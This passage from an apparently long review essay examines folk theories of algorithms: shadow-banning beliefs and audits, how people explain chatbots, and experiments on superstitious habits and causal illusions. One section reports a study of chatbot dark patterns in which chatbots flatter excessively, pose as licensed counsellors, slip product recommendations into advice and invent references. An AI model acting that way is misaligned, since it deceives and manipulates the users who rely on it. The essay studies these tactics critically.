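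Disguising words may sometimes work, because a classifier trained on plainly worded examples can miss an unfamiliar substitute, at least until the platform retrains it. But the habit also has the features of a ritualised workaround, a practice that people repeat to steer or avoid an algorithm without testing whether it works. Someone who disguises a word and sees the post stay up will probably credit the disguise, although the plain word might have been equally safe. They could find out only by posting the plain word and risking removal, so people who keep up the habit don't learn whether they need it. If a platform drops its rule against a word, people who have stopped using that word are likely to be the last to notice.

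The harms are easier to establish than the benefits. One of Mayworm and colleagues' participants said that euphemisms confused some of the people they wanted to reach. Another felt unsafe and threatened on Twitter because they thought they had to obscure politicians' names. A transgender man stopped posting photographs of gender-affirming surgery on Facebook after the site removed some, even though Facebook's rules explicitly allow them. Stopping was a sensible response to a filter that did not follow the written rules, but it meant that people lost access to pictures those rules permit.

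Such self-censorship also hides errors from anyone who monitors the system. If users stop writing the kinds of posts that a filter wrongly removes, the number of wrongful removals falls and the filter appears to have improved. Moderators can't easily tell a cautious user from a malicious one. Nicholas gives the example of a troll who tries every misspelling of a sexist slur to see which one gets past the filter. He thinks hiding a moderation decision can be justified against such people because an open ban would show them what to change.

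### Folklore and denial

In *The shadow banning controversy* (2022), Savolainen treats beliefs about shadow bans as "algorithmic folklore", meaning stories and beliefs about moderation that people pass on informally and that can contradict the official account. She studied users' discussions mainly to learn what it is like to live under unstated rules, rather than to find out whether shadow bans exist. On this view, even a false story about a shadow ban can be informative. If thousands of people trade remedies for a penalty that no company will confirm, then whether or not the penalty exists, the platform has failed to make its rules clear.

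People who depend on Instagram for income need to know whether reports of shadow bans are true. In *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, Cotter (2023) examines who gets to decide. She interviewed 17 Instagram influencers, people who earn money or status from their following, and collected posts and videos in which influencers argued about shadow bans. She calls what she found "black box gaslighting". Only the company that runs Instagram can see inside its algorithm, so people treat the company as the authority on what the algorithm does. When the company says shadow bans don't exist, influencers begin to doubt what they have seen, and outsiders find their complaints less credible.

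Cotter's argument is strongest when a user's observation is right but her explanation may be wrong. An influencer may notice, correctly, that her posts no longer appear under a hashtag and conclude, perhaps wrongly, that Instagram is punishing her. When a company responds by denying that it "shadow bans" people, it tends to discredit both claims, though it may have evidence only against the second. Some of the people CDT surveyed and interviewed felt much as Cotter describes. Thakur reports that those who believed in shadow bans often felt gaslit by companies' public denials, and that many platforms probably do shadow ban in the broad sense.

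Still, some denials are true, and a user who mistook an ordinary week of low engagement for a shadow ban should become less confident after hearing one. Calling a denial "gaslighting" presumes that the user's original observation was correct. Researchers can't determine from interviews whether such observations usually are.

### Checking suspicions on Reddit and Twitter

Reddit offers a rare chance to check individual suspicions of shadow banning. Its administrators can hide everything an account posts, across the whole site, without telling the owner. But the moderators of a single forum can make such posts visible there, and one forum, r/ShadowBan, does so automatically. A program then tells anyone who posts there whether they are shadow banned and which of their recent posts Reddit has removed. In *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, Suchow,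 Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023) counted 94,173 requests for this check from 52,539 users over ten years, starting in 2011. Only 3,247, or 3.4%, came from accounts under a shadow ban. The researchers classify the other 96.6% as false suspicions.

This figure probably understates how well users judged their situation. Asking takes little effort, so some people will have posted out of curiosity or to rule out an unlikely cause. The figure also applies only to the narrow definition of a shadow ban. Reddit and its moderators can hide single posts without notice, and a user whose account was in good standing may have lost several posts this way. When Suchow and colleagues surveyed 500 people who had posted in the forum, 10.6% cited a removed post and 6.2% a removed comment as a reason they suspected a ban. Some of these people had correctly noticed that their writing was hidden, even though their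 account was not banned.

The most common reason in the survey, given by 16%, was less engagement than expected. This sign misleads people because ordinary slumps can far outnumber those caused by bans. Suppose that 1% of users are under a shadow ban, that 90% of them notice a slump, and that 20% of everyone else has a slump for ordinary reasons. Among 1,000 users, nine will have a slump and a ban, while 198 will have a slump and no ban. A user who notices a slump therefore has about a 4% chance of being under a ban. If 10% of users were under a ban, the chance would be about 33%.

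Whether users conclude that they have been shadow banned depends heavily on how common they think shadow bans are. Suchow and colleagues point out that a platform can change this belief without changing its software, by publicly admitting or denying that it uses shadow bans. This effect, which underlies Cotter's worry, does not depend on whether the statement is accurate.

Twitter denied shadow banning in 2018 and attributed some of the reported cases to bugs. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, tested this with three restrictions that anyone can detect from outside:

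- **Suggestion ban.** Twitter never suggests the account when someone types a search or a mention.
- **Search ban.** The account never appears in search results, even for its exact name.
- **Ghost ban.** A notice that the tweet is unavailable replaces the tweet in a conversation.

In April 2020 the researchers checked more than 2.5 million profiles. They started with random accounts, suspected bots, celebrities and members of the French parliament, and moved outwards to the people each account had interacted with. At least one of the three restrictions applied to 2.34% of profiles around the random accounts, 1.97% around the suspected bots, 0.74% around the celebrities and 0.50% around the politicians. The method records only restrictions actually in force and misses any reduction in feed ranking, so the true rates may be higher. Most of the restrictions were suggestion bans, the mildest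 kind. The crawl found 41,071 of these and 3,681 ghost bans.

Le Merrer and colleagues took the bug explanation to mean that restrictions were random, with each user having a 2.34% chance of being restricted. One group of 703 connected accounts should then have contained about 16 restricted ones, but it contained about 319. The probability of that happening by chance is around 10⁻³¹⁵. More generally, accounts with a restricted contact were nearly four times as likely to be restricted themselves. The researchers concluded that a random bug was an unlikely explanation.

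The crawl showed that Twitter was restricting some accounts without telling them, and that the restrictions came in clusters. The researchers were right that random bugs would not explain this pattern, but a faulty filter that reacts to a hashtag, or to a habit of retweeting in bulk, would also hit whole communities. So would a deliberate policy against spam. The crawl could not show whether the company intended the restrictions or whether political views had anything to do with them.

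*Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023) looked more closely at who was affected, repeatedly testing about 25,000 US accounts. According to Ibrahim and Girmay's summary, it found that shadow bans were rare and concentrated among accounts that behaved like bots. Hashtags including #Pride and #BLM were associated with bans in 2020 but not in 2021. An activist who suspected one of these hashtags in 2020 may have been right, but may have kept avoiding it for years after it had become harmless. Both studies describe Twitter before it became X, and X has since restricted the data access that academic studies relied on.

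### The TikTok audit of 2026

Neither Twitter study could measure whether a ranking algorithm shows one side's posts to fewer people, which is the usual accusation against TikTok. Most views there come from the For You feed, which recommends videos to people from accounts they don't follow. TikTok could therefore show a video to fewer people without a search test detecting it.

Ibrahim and Girmay chose 67 accounts, with about 2,500 to 22 million followers, that had taken a public position on US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, or Israel and Palestine. From 3 to 28 April 2026, a program recorded the plays, likes, comments, shares and saves of their recent videos every hour, producing 556,946 snapshots of 2,753 videos. The researchers combined the votes of three language models to classify each video's topic, and found 940 videos about one of the three issues. For the main comparison,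 they took a video's stance from the known position of the account, so the models' mistakes about stance could not affect it.

They measured reach as plays per thousand followers and compared the two sides using a statistic called Cliff's delta (δ). It takes every pairing of an account from one side with an account from the other, and subtracts the share in which one side's account has the higher reach from the share in which the other's does. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the sides are even. They also calculated p, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if stance made no difference. Researchers customarily treat a p below 0.05 as significant.

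The answer depends almost entirely on what counts as one observation:

| One observation is | Israel and Palestine | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| An account | 25 accounts, δ = 0.06, p = 0.81 | 31 accounts, δ = 0.08, p = 0.71 |
| A video | About 450 videos, δ = 0.24, p = 0.0004 | About 460 videos, δ = 0.40, p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| An hourly snapshot | About 90,000 snapshots, p = 7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ | About 72,000 snapshots, p too small for the software to represent |

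The top row shows no sign that TikTok suppresses pro-Palestinian and anti-Trump videos, although the bottom row looks like overwhelming proof that it does. In the top row, a δ of 0.06 means that if each of the 13 pro-Israel accounts is paired with each of the 12 pro-Palestinian accounts, the pro-Israel account wins about 83 of the 156 pairings and loses about 73.

The error in the bottom row is pseudoreplication, treating repeated measurements of one thing as if they were measurements of many things. An example would be measuring 25 people 3,600 times each and reporting the heights of 90,000 people. A video with 10,000 plays at noon will have about 10,000 at one o'clock, so recording it again adds a row to the data but almost no information.

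Statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of measurements per item and r is the correlation between measurements of the same item. The 940 videos had about 184 snapshots each, and r was 0.98, so the design effect is about 180. Dividing the 173,050 snapshots by 180 gives the equivalent of about 960 independent observations, roughly one per video. Even 960 is too high for comparing the two sides, because the videos come from only a few dozen accounts, and videos from the same account share an audience, a style and a language.

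Ibrahim and Girmay then checked how often each method gives a false alarm. They assigned accounts to sides at random 3,000 times, which removed any real effect of stance. A sound test should find a significant gap in about 5% of these trials. The comparison by account found one in 4%, and the comparison by snapshot in 95%.

When 25 accounts are divided at random, one side will happen to get a few more of the accounts whose videos take off. A test checks whether the gap between the sides is larger than chance would produce, and the gap it allows for chance shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. For Israel and Palestine the design effect was 196, so the snapshot test allows for gaps about 14 times smaller than the videos really produce by chance. On a rough calculation with the normal curve, that mistake alone would cause false alarms 89% of the time. The similarity between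 videos from the same account increases the error further, and so would collecting more hourly data.

Pseudoreplication does not fully explain the table. Ibrahim and Girmay describe the effect size as essentially unchanged across units, but for Trump δ falls from 0.40 by video to 0.08 by account. A likely reason is that some accounts posted far more than others (one contributed 164 videos to a topic, others just one), so a comparison by video mostly reflects the busiest accounts.

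The two sides also differed in ways other than their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one, but on this topic, accounts with more followers got hardly any more plays. An account with 3.6 times the followers of another but the same number of plays would get only 28% as many plays per follower, and so would look suppressed. Pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic, while pro-Israel accounts used almost none. The program first recorded the typical pro-Israel video 128 hours after its release, but the typical pro-Palestinian video within an hour. Looking only at videos in English, the researchers again found no significant gap between accounts.

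### What the audit leaves open

The audit can't exclude a fairly large bias. Its 95% confidence intervals for δ extend to 0.49 for Trump and 0.51 for Israel and Palestine. At a δ of 0.5, one side wins three pairings out of four, which most people on the losing side would consider serious. Converted from logarithms, a further analysis that adjusted for followers and the age of each video found that pro-Trump videos got about 2.3 times as many plays as anti-Trump ones, with an interval from 0.9 to 6 times. The gap is not statistically significant, and it is even further from significance under a stricter test. But Ibrahim and Girmay say that their account-level results rule out moderate-to-large suppression, which is hard to reconcile with an interval that includes a sixfold difference. It would be safer to say that they found no good evidence of it. On immigration they had only 21 videos from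 11 accounts and rightly drew no conclusion.

The audit's design also limits which accusations it can test. It compares opposing sides, so it would not detect TikTok holding back all political videos equally. It represents each account by its median video, so it could miss a penalty on a few posts, which is what many users complain of. It covers only 26 days on one platform. Another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, used automated accounts to examine TikTok's recommendations during the 2024 US election and found partisan skews. The two results are compatible because the studies cover different periods and measure different things.

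The audit did find one clear difference. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos received more likes, shares and saves per view than videos from the opposing side (δ of 0.51 and 0.64, respectively), though not noticeably more comments. This shows that the method can detect a large effect when there is one. Ibrahim and Girmay think the difference fits an unusually devoted audience better than suppression, and they may be right, but suppression could produce the same pattern. If TikTok stopped recommending a video to strangers, the remaining viewers would mostly be followers, who are more likely to press "like", so engagement per view would rise. View counts can't separate the effects of ranking from those of audience behaviour, and Ibrahim and Girmay acknowledge that only TikTok's own records could.

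### Where users' proofs fail, and where denials do

People who suspect a shadow ban are often advised to make an unreliable comparison between accounts. Inforrm (2022), a blog on media law, suggested that a Black creator compare their TikTok views with those of a white creator who has a similar following. Matching by follower count is sensible, but it doesn't control for language, subject, timing or audience. A single pair also provides very little evidence, because the Black creator would have fewer views in about half of such pairs even if the platform treated both groups exactly alike.

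Creators also commit pseudoreplication, which means counting related observations as independent evidence. Someone whose last 20 videos have all done badly may feel that they have 20 pieces of evidence, but a single cause, such as viewers tiring of the format or the start of the school holidays, could have affected all 20. Professionals make the same mistake. Ibrahim and Girmay criticise a peer-reviewed comparison of 318 TikTok videos about the 2021 fighting between Israelis and Palestinians for counting every video as independent. They also criticise an advocacy group's comparison of hashtag totals on TikTok and Instagram for having no independent unit at all.

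Checking from a second account is a much better test if the suspected restriction affects search or the display of replies. Le Merrer and colleagues did essentially this millions of times. The second account shouldn't belong to a follower, as Inforrm warns, because filters such as X's may exempt followers. The test is nearly useless for feed ranking, because a stranger's feed leaves out almost all posts anyway.

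A company's denial of shadow banning proves little unless the company says exactly what it is denying. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (2025), a philosophy essay on the Blog of the APA, calls the usual denial a semantic sleight of hand, in which the platform moderates posts without telling the people who wrote them but says that this isn't what it understood by shadow banning. Gillespie's *Do Not Recommend* (2022), however, names YouTube and Facebook as the platforms that have most clearly acknowledged reducing the reach of what they call borderline content. Facebook's owner also holds a patent, filed in 2011, on a way of showing a blocked comment to its author so that the author doesn't realise it is blocked. In *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*, an article for *The Atlantic*, Nicholas describes the patent and quotes the company's reply that its patents don't necessarily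 cover technology it uses. The reply is fair, since a patent shows only that a company has thought of something.

A company that denies a shadow ban can also confirm that users did lose visibility. Nicholas recounts two such cases. When videos with the hashtags #BlackLivesMatter and #GeorgeFloyd suddenly lost views, activists accused TikTok of a shadow ban, and TikTok blamed a technical glitch. When Twitter's search box stopped suggesting the names of prominent Republicans, the company said that a bug had affected hundreds of thousands of accounts across the political spectrum. If the companies' explanations were true, the users had misjudged the reason but noticed a real fault, and noticing the fault matters more for oversight than identifying the reason correctly.

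Only the platform can run or permit the kind of experiment needed to settle whether a ranking algorithm is biased. Huszár and colleagues (2022) had access to one at Twitter, which had kept a group of users off its ranking algorithm. Twitter had chosen the group at random, so differences between what these users and others saw could be attributed to the algorithm. According to Ibrahim and Girmay, the study found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries, but found no significant link between an individual politician's party and how much the algorithm amplified that politician. The same data could therefore give different answers about bias for a party and for one of its members.

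## Interviews and surveys on how people explain chatbots

Unlike feeds, chatbots answer in ordinary language. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* argues that people can therefore deal with a chatbot through the same mental channel they use for human conversation, and that they form beliefs about its mind quickly and with little effort. Users trying to understand a chatbot can also ask it to explain itself, and it will answer, though its explanation may not be reliable.

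A chatbot's answers also vary from one run to the next. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, first let people write their own hotel booking requests, but the replies were so inconsistent that the researchers gave everyone in the main study the same tested prompts. A chatbot user can allow for this variation by repeating a request twenty times and reading every answer, a test that isn't available to someone who suspects a shadow ban.

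### Where the answers come from

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, two US organisations, asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that analyses their data, reports that 45% thought the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Random guessing among the four answers would have been right 25% of the time, so many of the 28% may have guessed.

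Users can check the database theory's predictions. If a chatbot looked up exact answers, the same question should always get the same reply, and a question with no stored answer should get none. Yet regular users did no better than anyone else, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database. Only 49% of users knew that chatbots can make things up, compared with 52% of non-users. This gap is well within the survey's sampling error, although the blog post calls it surprising. Frequent users did better on a question about how AI learns to write. Across the whole sample, 39% correctly said that it reads huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers had written rules for writing.

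Regular users may have some evidence for the database theory, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes a language model from the product built around it, which may include search and other tools. The database theory describes the model poorly but is partly correct about some products. It is still risky, because someone who holds it will assume that a confident statement has a source behind it. The blog post suggests that this leads to unwarranted trust, which is plausible, but it does not compare how much people with different theories trusted the answers.

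*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study how such theories arise. Participants interpreted terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from trying chatbots out, and compared chatbots with familiar objects. Each of these methods can mislead. "Machine learning" could easily suggest that a chatbot learns from every conversation, and a comparison with a search engine leads to the database theory. Li and colleagues found that the theories covered the sources of a chatbot's knowledge, its characteristics and what users expect of it, and that they shaped people's strategies for using it.

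Knowing how chatbots work seems to help people judge what chatbots can do. *GenAI-101*, a survey of 568 undergraduates, found that students often overestimated chatbots, but those who knew more about how the technology works estimated more accurately. This is only a correlation, and perhaps careful students do better on both measures. What counts as an overestimate also changes as the models improve, so a student who expected too much of one model may have had roughly the right expectations for its successor.

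### What a chatbot remembers and who gets the data

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) sorts users' ideas about chatbot memory into four groups. Some users thought memory lasts for a single conversation and disappears when they close the window, so they started a new chat when the chatbot got stuck on a flawed instruction. Others saw memory as an extension of the model's training data, or as an active way of processing information, and many admitted they did not understand it.

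Lin's account of memory explains why this habit often works and when it might fail. A chatbot can hold information in three places:

- **The model's weights.** These are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same during ordinary use.
- **The context.** This is the text that the model receives as input, including the conversation so far.
- **External storage.** This includes profiles, logs and documents that the company keeps outside the model, and the product can insert parts of them into later conversations.

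Starting a new chat clears the old conversation from the context but does not delete anything stored outside it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of the memories that ChatGPT stores about its users, gives the example of an entry recording that the user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. Someone who believes that each conversation vanishes would have no reason to look for such an entry or delete it.

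The belief that chatbots learn from their users is also partly right. A chatbot's weights don't change during a conversation, but the company may keep the conversation and use it to train a later model.

Wang and colleagues studied where people think their information goes. They asked 21 people in the United States to start booking a New York hotel with Google's chatbot, Gemini, and with OpenAI's ChatGPT, which used a plug-in from the travel company Expedia. Participants entered invented personal details and then drew the route that the data took. Their drawings for Gemini fell into four groups:

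| Picture of Gemini | Participants | Where the data goes |
|---|---|---|
| Key player | 4 | Gemini handles the booking and exchanges data with Google |
| Medium | 4 | Gemini passes everything to Google, which does the work |
| Representation | 4 | Gemini and Google are the same thing |
| Agent | 9 | Gemini deals directly with the hotel service, and Google as a company plays no part |

For ChatGPT, all 21 participants drew the agent picture, in which data goes from the user to the chatbot and on to Expedia. None of them included OpenAI in the data flow, although it runs ChatGPT and receives whatever people type into it. Participants also trusted this arrangement more than Gemini's, even though it involved an extra company.

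Google's fame probably explains much of the difference. Participants had opinions about Google from years of using its other products, and one refused to give Gemini his payment details because of Google's record on privacy. Few people had a comparable history with OpenAI. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies' reputations influenced the answers, and Expedia's good reputation may also have reassured people. Still, someone who overlooks OpenAI's role is unlikely to ask what the company does with their data.

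### Whether it has a mind

People mostly deny that chatbots have feelings or intentions, but a short video can shift their answers. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a November 2024 experiment with 470 US adults who had no special knowledge of computing. They randomly assigned each person to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third as possible companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

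| Capacities | Average rating after the companion video | Average rating in the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions or free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so its viewers had drawn conclusions that went beyond the script. But the effect was only about half a point, and even these viewers rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale. Although they attributed more of a mind to language models than viewers of the tool video did, they trusted the models' output less (4.31 against 4.77).

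Chen and colleagues found the same effect in August 2025 with 604 new participants. Ratings of the ten cognitive capacities included in both studies had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22, although the models had improved. The researchers suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology.

The second study also tested whether the videos changed behaviour. Each participant answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. According to one response, for example, people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but diving there is completely banned. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the group averages hardly differed, ranging from 74% to 77%.

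The machine video made people more careful about contradictions. Overall, participants agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent responses and 62% of its contradictory ones. Those who had watched the machine video agreed with 87% and 57%. Someone who ignored Theta and guessed would agree with it half the time, so these viewers gave its contradictory responses little weight. But participants were no better at resisting errors. They agreed with Theta 80% of the time when it was wrong and 71% when it was right, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer from memory, and a fluent, consistent mistake is much harder to catch than a contradiction, which a reader can notice without knowing the subject.

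These results suggest that what people say they believe doesn't reliably predict what they do. The companion video changed people's ratings but not how often they followed Theta. Some participants may also have given the ratings they thought the researchers wanted, because they had just watched a video about companionship. In interviews, someone who says that a chatbot "wants" to please them may be using a figure of speech. Self-reports also can't establish how often people act on a theory in daily life, or whether the resulting prompting habits work.

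### Whom people blame

Beliefs about a chatbot's intentions matter more when it misleads someone. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular users, all under 30, about 11 conversations. For each conversation, participants compared a neutral reply with one containing a "dark pattern", which the researchers define as a manipulative or deceptive tactic, intended or not. Thirty-one participants noticed when a chatbot put product recommendations into advice about sleep, but only 17 noticed excessive flattery. People probably notice these tactics less often in everyday use, since the interviewer asked each time whether anything felt manipulative.

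Participants blamed different parties for different tactics. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When it supplied academic references that were probably invented, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. Participants may have seen the false licence as the company's decision and the false references as more of a malfunction. Six participants blamed the user for being taken in by flattery. One thought that a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area".

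Interview participants explained the chatbot's replies in different ways. Some thought it was trying to persuade them, and others said it was merely predicting text. A third group accepted that it has no inner life but still described its replies as if it cared or felt disappointed. Shi and colleagues suggest that people who think the chatbot has intentions may become less cautious, as they might with a friendly person, while people who think it has none may overlook subtle manipulation. Both effects are plausible, but the study did not measure either.

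Shi and colleagues argue that responsibility should rest with the organisations behind a chatbot. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. Users who blame the model or themselves may never complain to the company, just as Facebook users who didn't know about the filter blamed their friends for its effects.

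### Contradictory pictures and borrowed prompts

People don't necessarily settle on one theory as they gain experience. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at a US university, 35 of whom used chatbots or similar tools. They describe a cycle in which a student notices a risk after a failure, such as an invented fact, then checks the output or changes the prompt, and then finds a reason to accept the remaining risk. The next failure starts the cycle again.

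Viana and colleagues found that users switch between seeing the same chatbot as an instrument and as something like a person, depending on the risk they are dealing with. A student might, for instance, excuse an invented reference as the kind of slip any assistant makes, but call the chatbot a mere tool when asked who wrote the essay. Each view may be useful where the student applies it. But a student who holds both can explain almost any result, taking a good answer as a sign that the chatbot understands and a bad one as a sign that it is only a machine, so it is hard for any failure to change the student's mind. Each student gave a single hour-long interview, so the evidence about how their views changed relies on their memory.

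Users also pick up theories from one another when they copy prompts. Gunderson (2026), in *DON’T WORRY ABOUT FORMALITIES*, followed a prompt known as "the eigenprompt" as people on X shared and modified it. She found that the versions expressed assumptions and ideals about the intelligence, inner life and emotions of language models. She calls such prompts algorithmic folklore, the term Savolainen used for stories about shadow bans. Unlike the claims in those stories, a prompt's assumptions about the chatbot may be unstated, so someone can paste it in without considering them and then pass it on because the next answer was good.

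### Mistakes and open disputes

Some beliefs about chatbots are plainly wrong, but experts disagree about others. Lin lists six misconceptions, two of which come in opposite versions, and argues that each contains some truth.

| Belief | What is right about it | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Initial training teaches the model to predict the next token | Further training changes its behaviour, and a product can add tools |
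| It gives the average of the internet | Training favours common patterns | The model learns a wide range of continuations, and bland answers mostly reflect the company's choices |
| It copies its training data | Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights don't change during use, but a product may store information elsewhere | Each version ignores some of the places where information can be |
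| Safety training is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | Safety training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models perform many tasks well but lack human bodies and experience | Skill at a task doesn't prove a human-like mind, and lacking such a mind doesn't make the skill trivial |

Evidence can settle most of the first five claims. Researchers can check whether a passage matches the training data, and a company knows what it stores. Evidence also counts against the claim that chatbots produce an average of existing text. Lin cites AlphaEvolve, a system that combines language models with automated search. Researchers tried it on 67 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several, which an average of existing text could not do.

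The sixth is harder to call a misconception. Lin asserts that current systems have no human-like understanding, unified beliefs or intentions, or consciousness, but concludes that his framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand, reason or have agency. Both can be true only if a system could understand or have agency in a way that isn't human-like, and much of the expert dispute is about whether one could. Rating a chatbot two out of seven for having intentions is therefore not the same sort of mistake as thinking that a human types its replies.

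Lin also points out that experts and officials hold folk theories, because "folk" describes the kind of explanation rather than the person giving it. He finds several in scientific publishers' rules for authors. The American Psychological Association, for example, warns authors that the organisation running an AI system will probably have access to whatever they enter. Lin objects that this treats alike products that store and reuse data in very different ways. He is right about the products, but authors usually can't inspect them, and the warning leads to sensible caution. The warning also mentions the organisation behind the system, which all 21 of Wang and colleagues' participants left out of their drawings of ChatGPT.

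## Experiments on how people learn hidden rules and acquire superstitions

In an experiment, unlike in an interview, researchers can choose the hidden rule, or use no rule at all, and see what people come to believe. Some of the earliest evidence on how useless habits arise came from experiments with hungry pigeons.

### How a useless habit survives

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described feeding pigeons by clock every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird kept turning counter-clockwise, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

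Skinner attributed the rituals to coincidence. A bird happens to be turning when food appears, so it turns more often. It is then more likely to be turning when the next food appears, which strengthens the habit again. Many turns go unrewarded, but an occasional coincidence is enough to keep the habit going. One of Skinner's birds had learned to hop from side to side. After he switched off the timed feeder, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. It started hopping again when the food returned.

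Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, came to doubt this explanation after closer observation. They fed four pigeons on a timer and recorded what each bird did in every second between meals. Just after eating, the birds circled, flapped their wings or pecked at the floor. These activities rarely coincided with food, so accidental rewards can't easily explain them. Over the sessions, all four birds came to peck at the wall around the food opening later in the interval. In the early sessions, three of them had mostly kept their heads in the opening at that stage, so this was the act that most often coincided with food. On Skinner's account it should have grown stronger, but the birds abruptly switched to pecking, which is how pigeons eat. Staddon and Simmelhag thought the birds were mostly responding to expected food as they would to food itself, though they admitted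 that this did not cover every case. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) tested rival explanations and also found that pigeons directed most of their behaviour at the wall with the food opening.

Skinner stood by his observation. In a later book, *Upon Further Reflection*, he wrote that he was "quite sure" of it and had often repeated it in lectures. The later experiments concentrated on birds whose habits had already settled, so the two sides may partly have been describing different things. For this reason, Ono (1990) questions in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans* whether those experiments replicated Skinner's. Coincidence could start a ritual even if the animal's nature determines which rituals last. People also bring existing habits to a new situation. Someone who pleads with a chatbot probably didn't start doing so by chance, since they might also plead with a reluctant person.

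Ono ran a version of the experiment with people in 1987. He put 20 students, one at a time, in a booth with three levers and a counter that added points regardless of what they did. Only a few developed lasting rituals. One woman gained a point as she jumped to the floor, so she kept jumping, and she gained another when she touched the ceiling with her slipper. She kept jumping at the ceiling until about 25 minutes into the session, when she stopped, perhaps because she was tired.

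People can also keep a habit they don't believe in. The calculator users Norman observed kept pressing the clear button, and he remarked in 1983 that people keep such steps even when they know they are unnecessary, partly because the steps take so little effort.

### Illusions of causality

Psychologists also ask people directly how well an action works. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* describes a classic experiment by Alloy and Abramson, in which participants pressed a button and judged how much control they had over a green light. When the button had no effect, people were more likely to overestimate their control if the light came on often than if it came on rarely.

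Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review 20 years of their own experiments on such errors. In a typical experiment, participants see the records of several dozen invented patients, some of whom took a drug, and then rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The standard measure of whether it works is a difference between two probabilities:

Δp = P(recovery with the drug) − P(recovery without the drug)

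If 80% of patients recover with the drug and 80% recover without it, the difference between the two rates (Δp) is zero, and there is no evidence that the drug does anything. Participants often rate it as effective anyway, because they give too much weight to the patients who took it and recovered. The illusion is stronger when recovery is common and when most people take the drug, since both increase the number of such patients.

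This helps explain why habits that take little effort last. In one of the experiments, participants decided which patients should receive a useless drug. When the drug had no side effects, they gave it more often, so they saw fewer patients recover without it and believed in it more strongly. Because belief also encourages use, the two reinforce each other. Hearsay can start this cycle too, since people who already expect a remedy to work tend to use it more. *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior* examines this effect. Pleading with a chatbot takes only a few seconds, and because the chatbot usually answers well anyway, good answers will often follow the pleading by coincidence.

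People can also acquire the illusion by watching. Matute and colleagues paired each participant who gave out the drug with another who only watched the same sequence of patients, and both groups formed similar illusions. Someone who reads a thread of other people's successful prompts is in a similar position to the observers, except that the thread probably leaves out the failures.

More experience might be expected to cure the illusion. The Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard theory of learning, predicts that it will. In this model, each new case changes the strength of a mental link in proportion to the learner's surprise:

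ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength of the link between the drug and recovery, and α and β set the speed of learning. The value of λ is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not, while ΣV is how strongly the learner expects recovery, given everything present. At first, the learner credits the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. As the learner sees more patients recover without it, they attribute recovery to the background instead, and V falls towards zero.

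Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, tested this prediction with 150 students. Half rated a drug after seeing 48 patients and half after seeing 288. In both groups, 75% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. The students who saw 288 patients rated the drug about as highly as those who saw 48. The illusion that the drug worked weakened among students who had to give a new rating after every 48 patients, perhaps because the questions made them compare treated and untreated patients. A single-session experiment can't show what years of experience would do, but this one suggests that people need to stop and check as well as see more cases.

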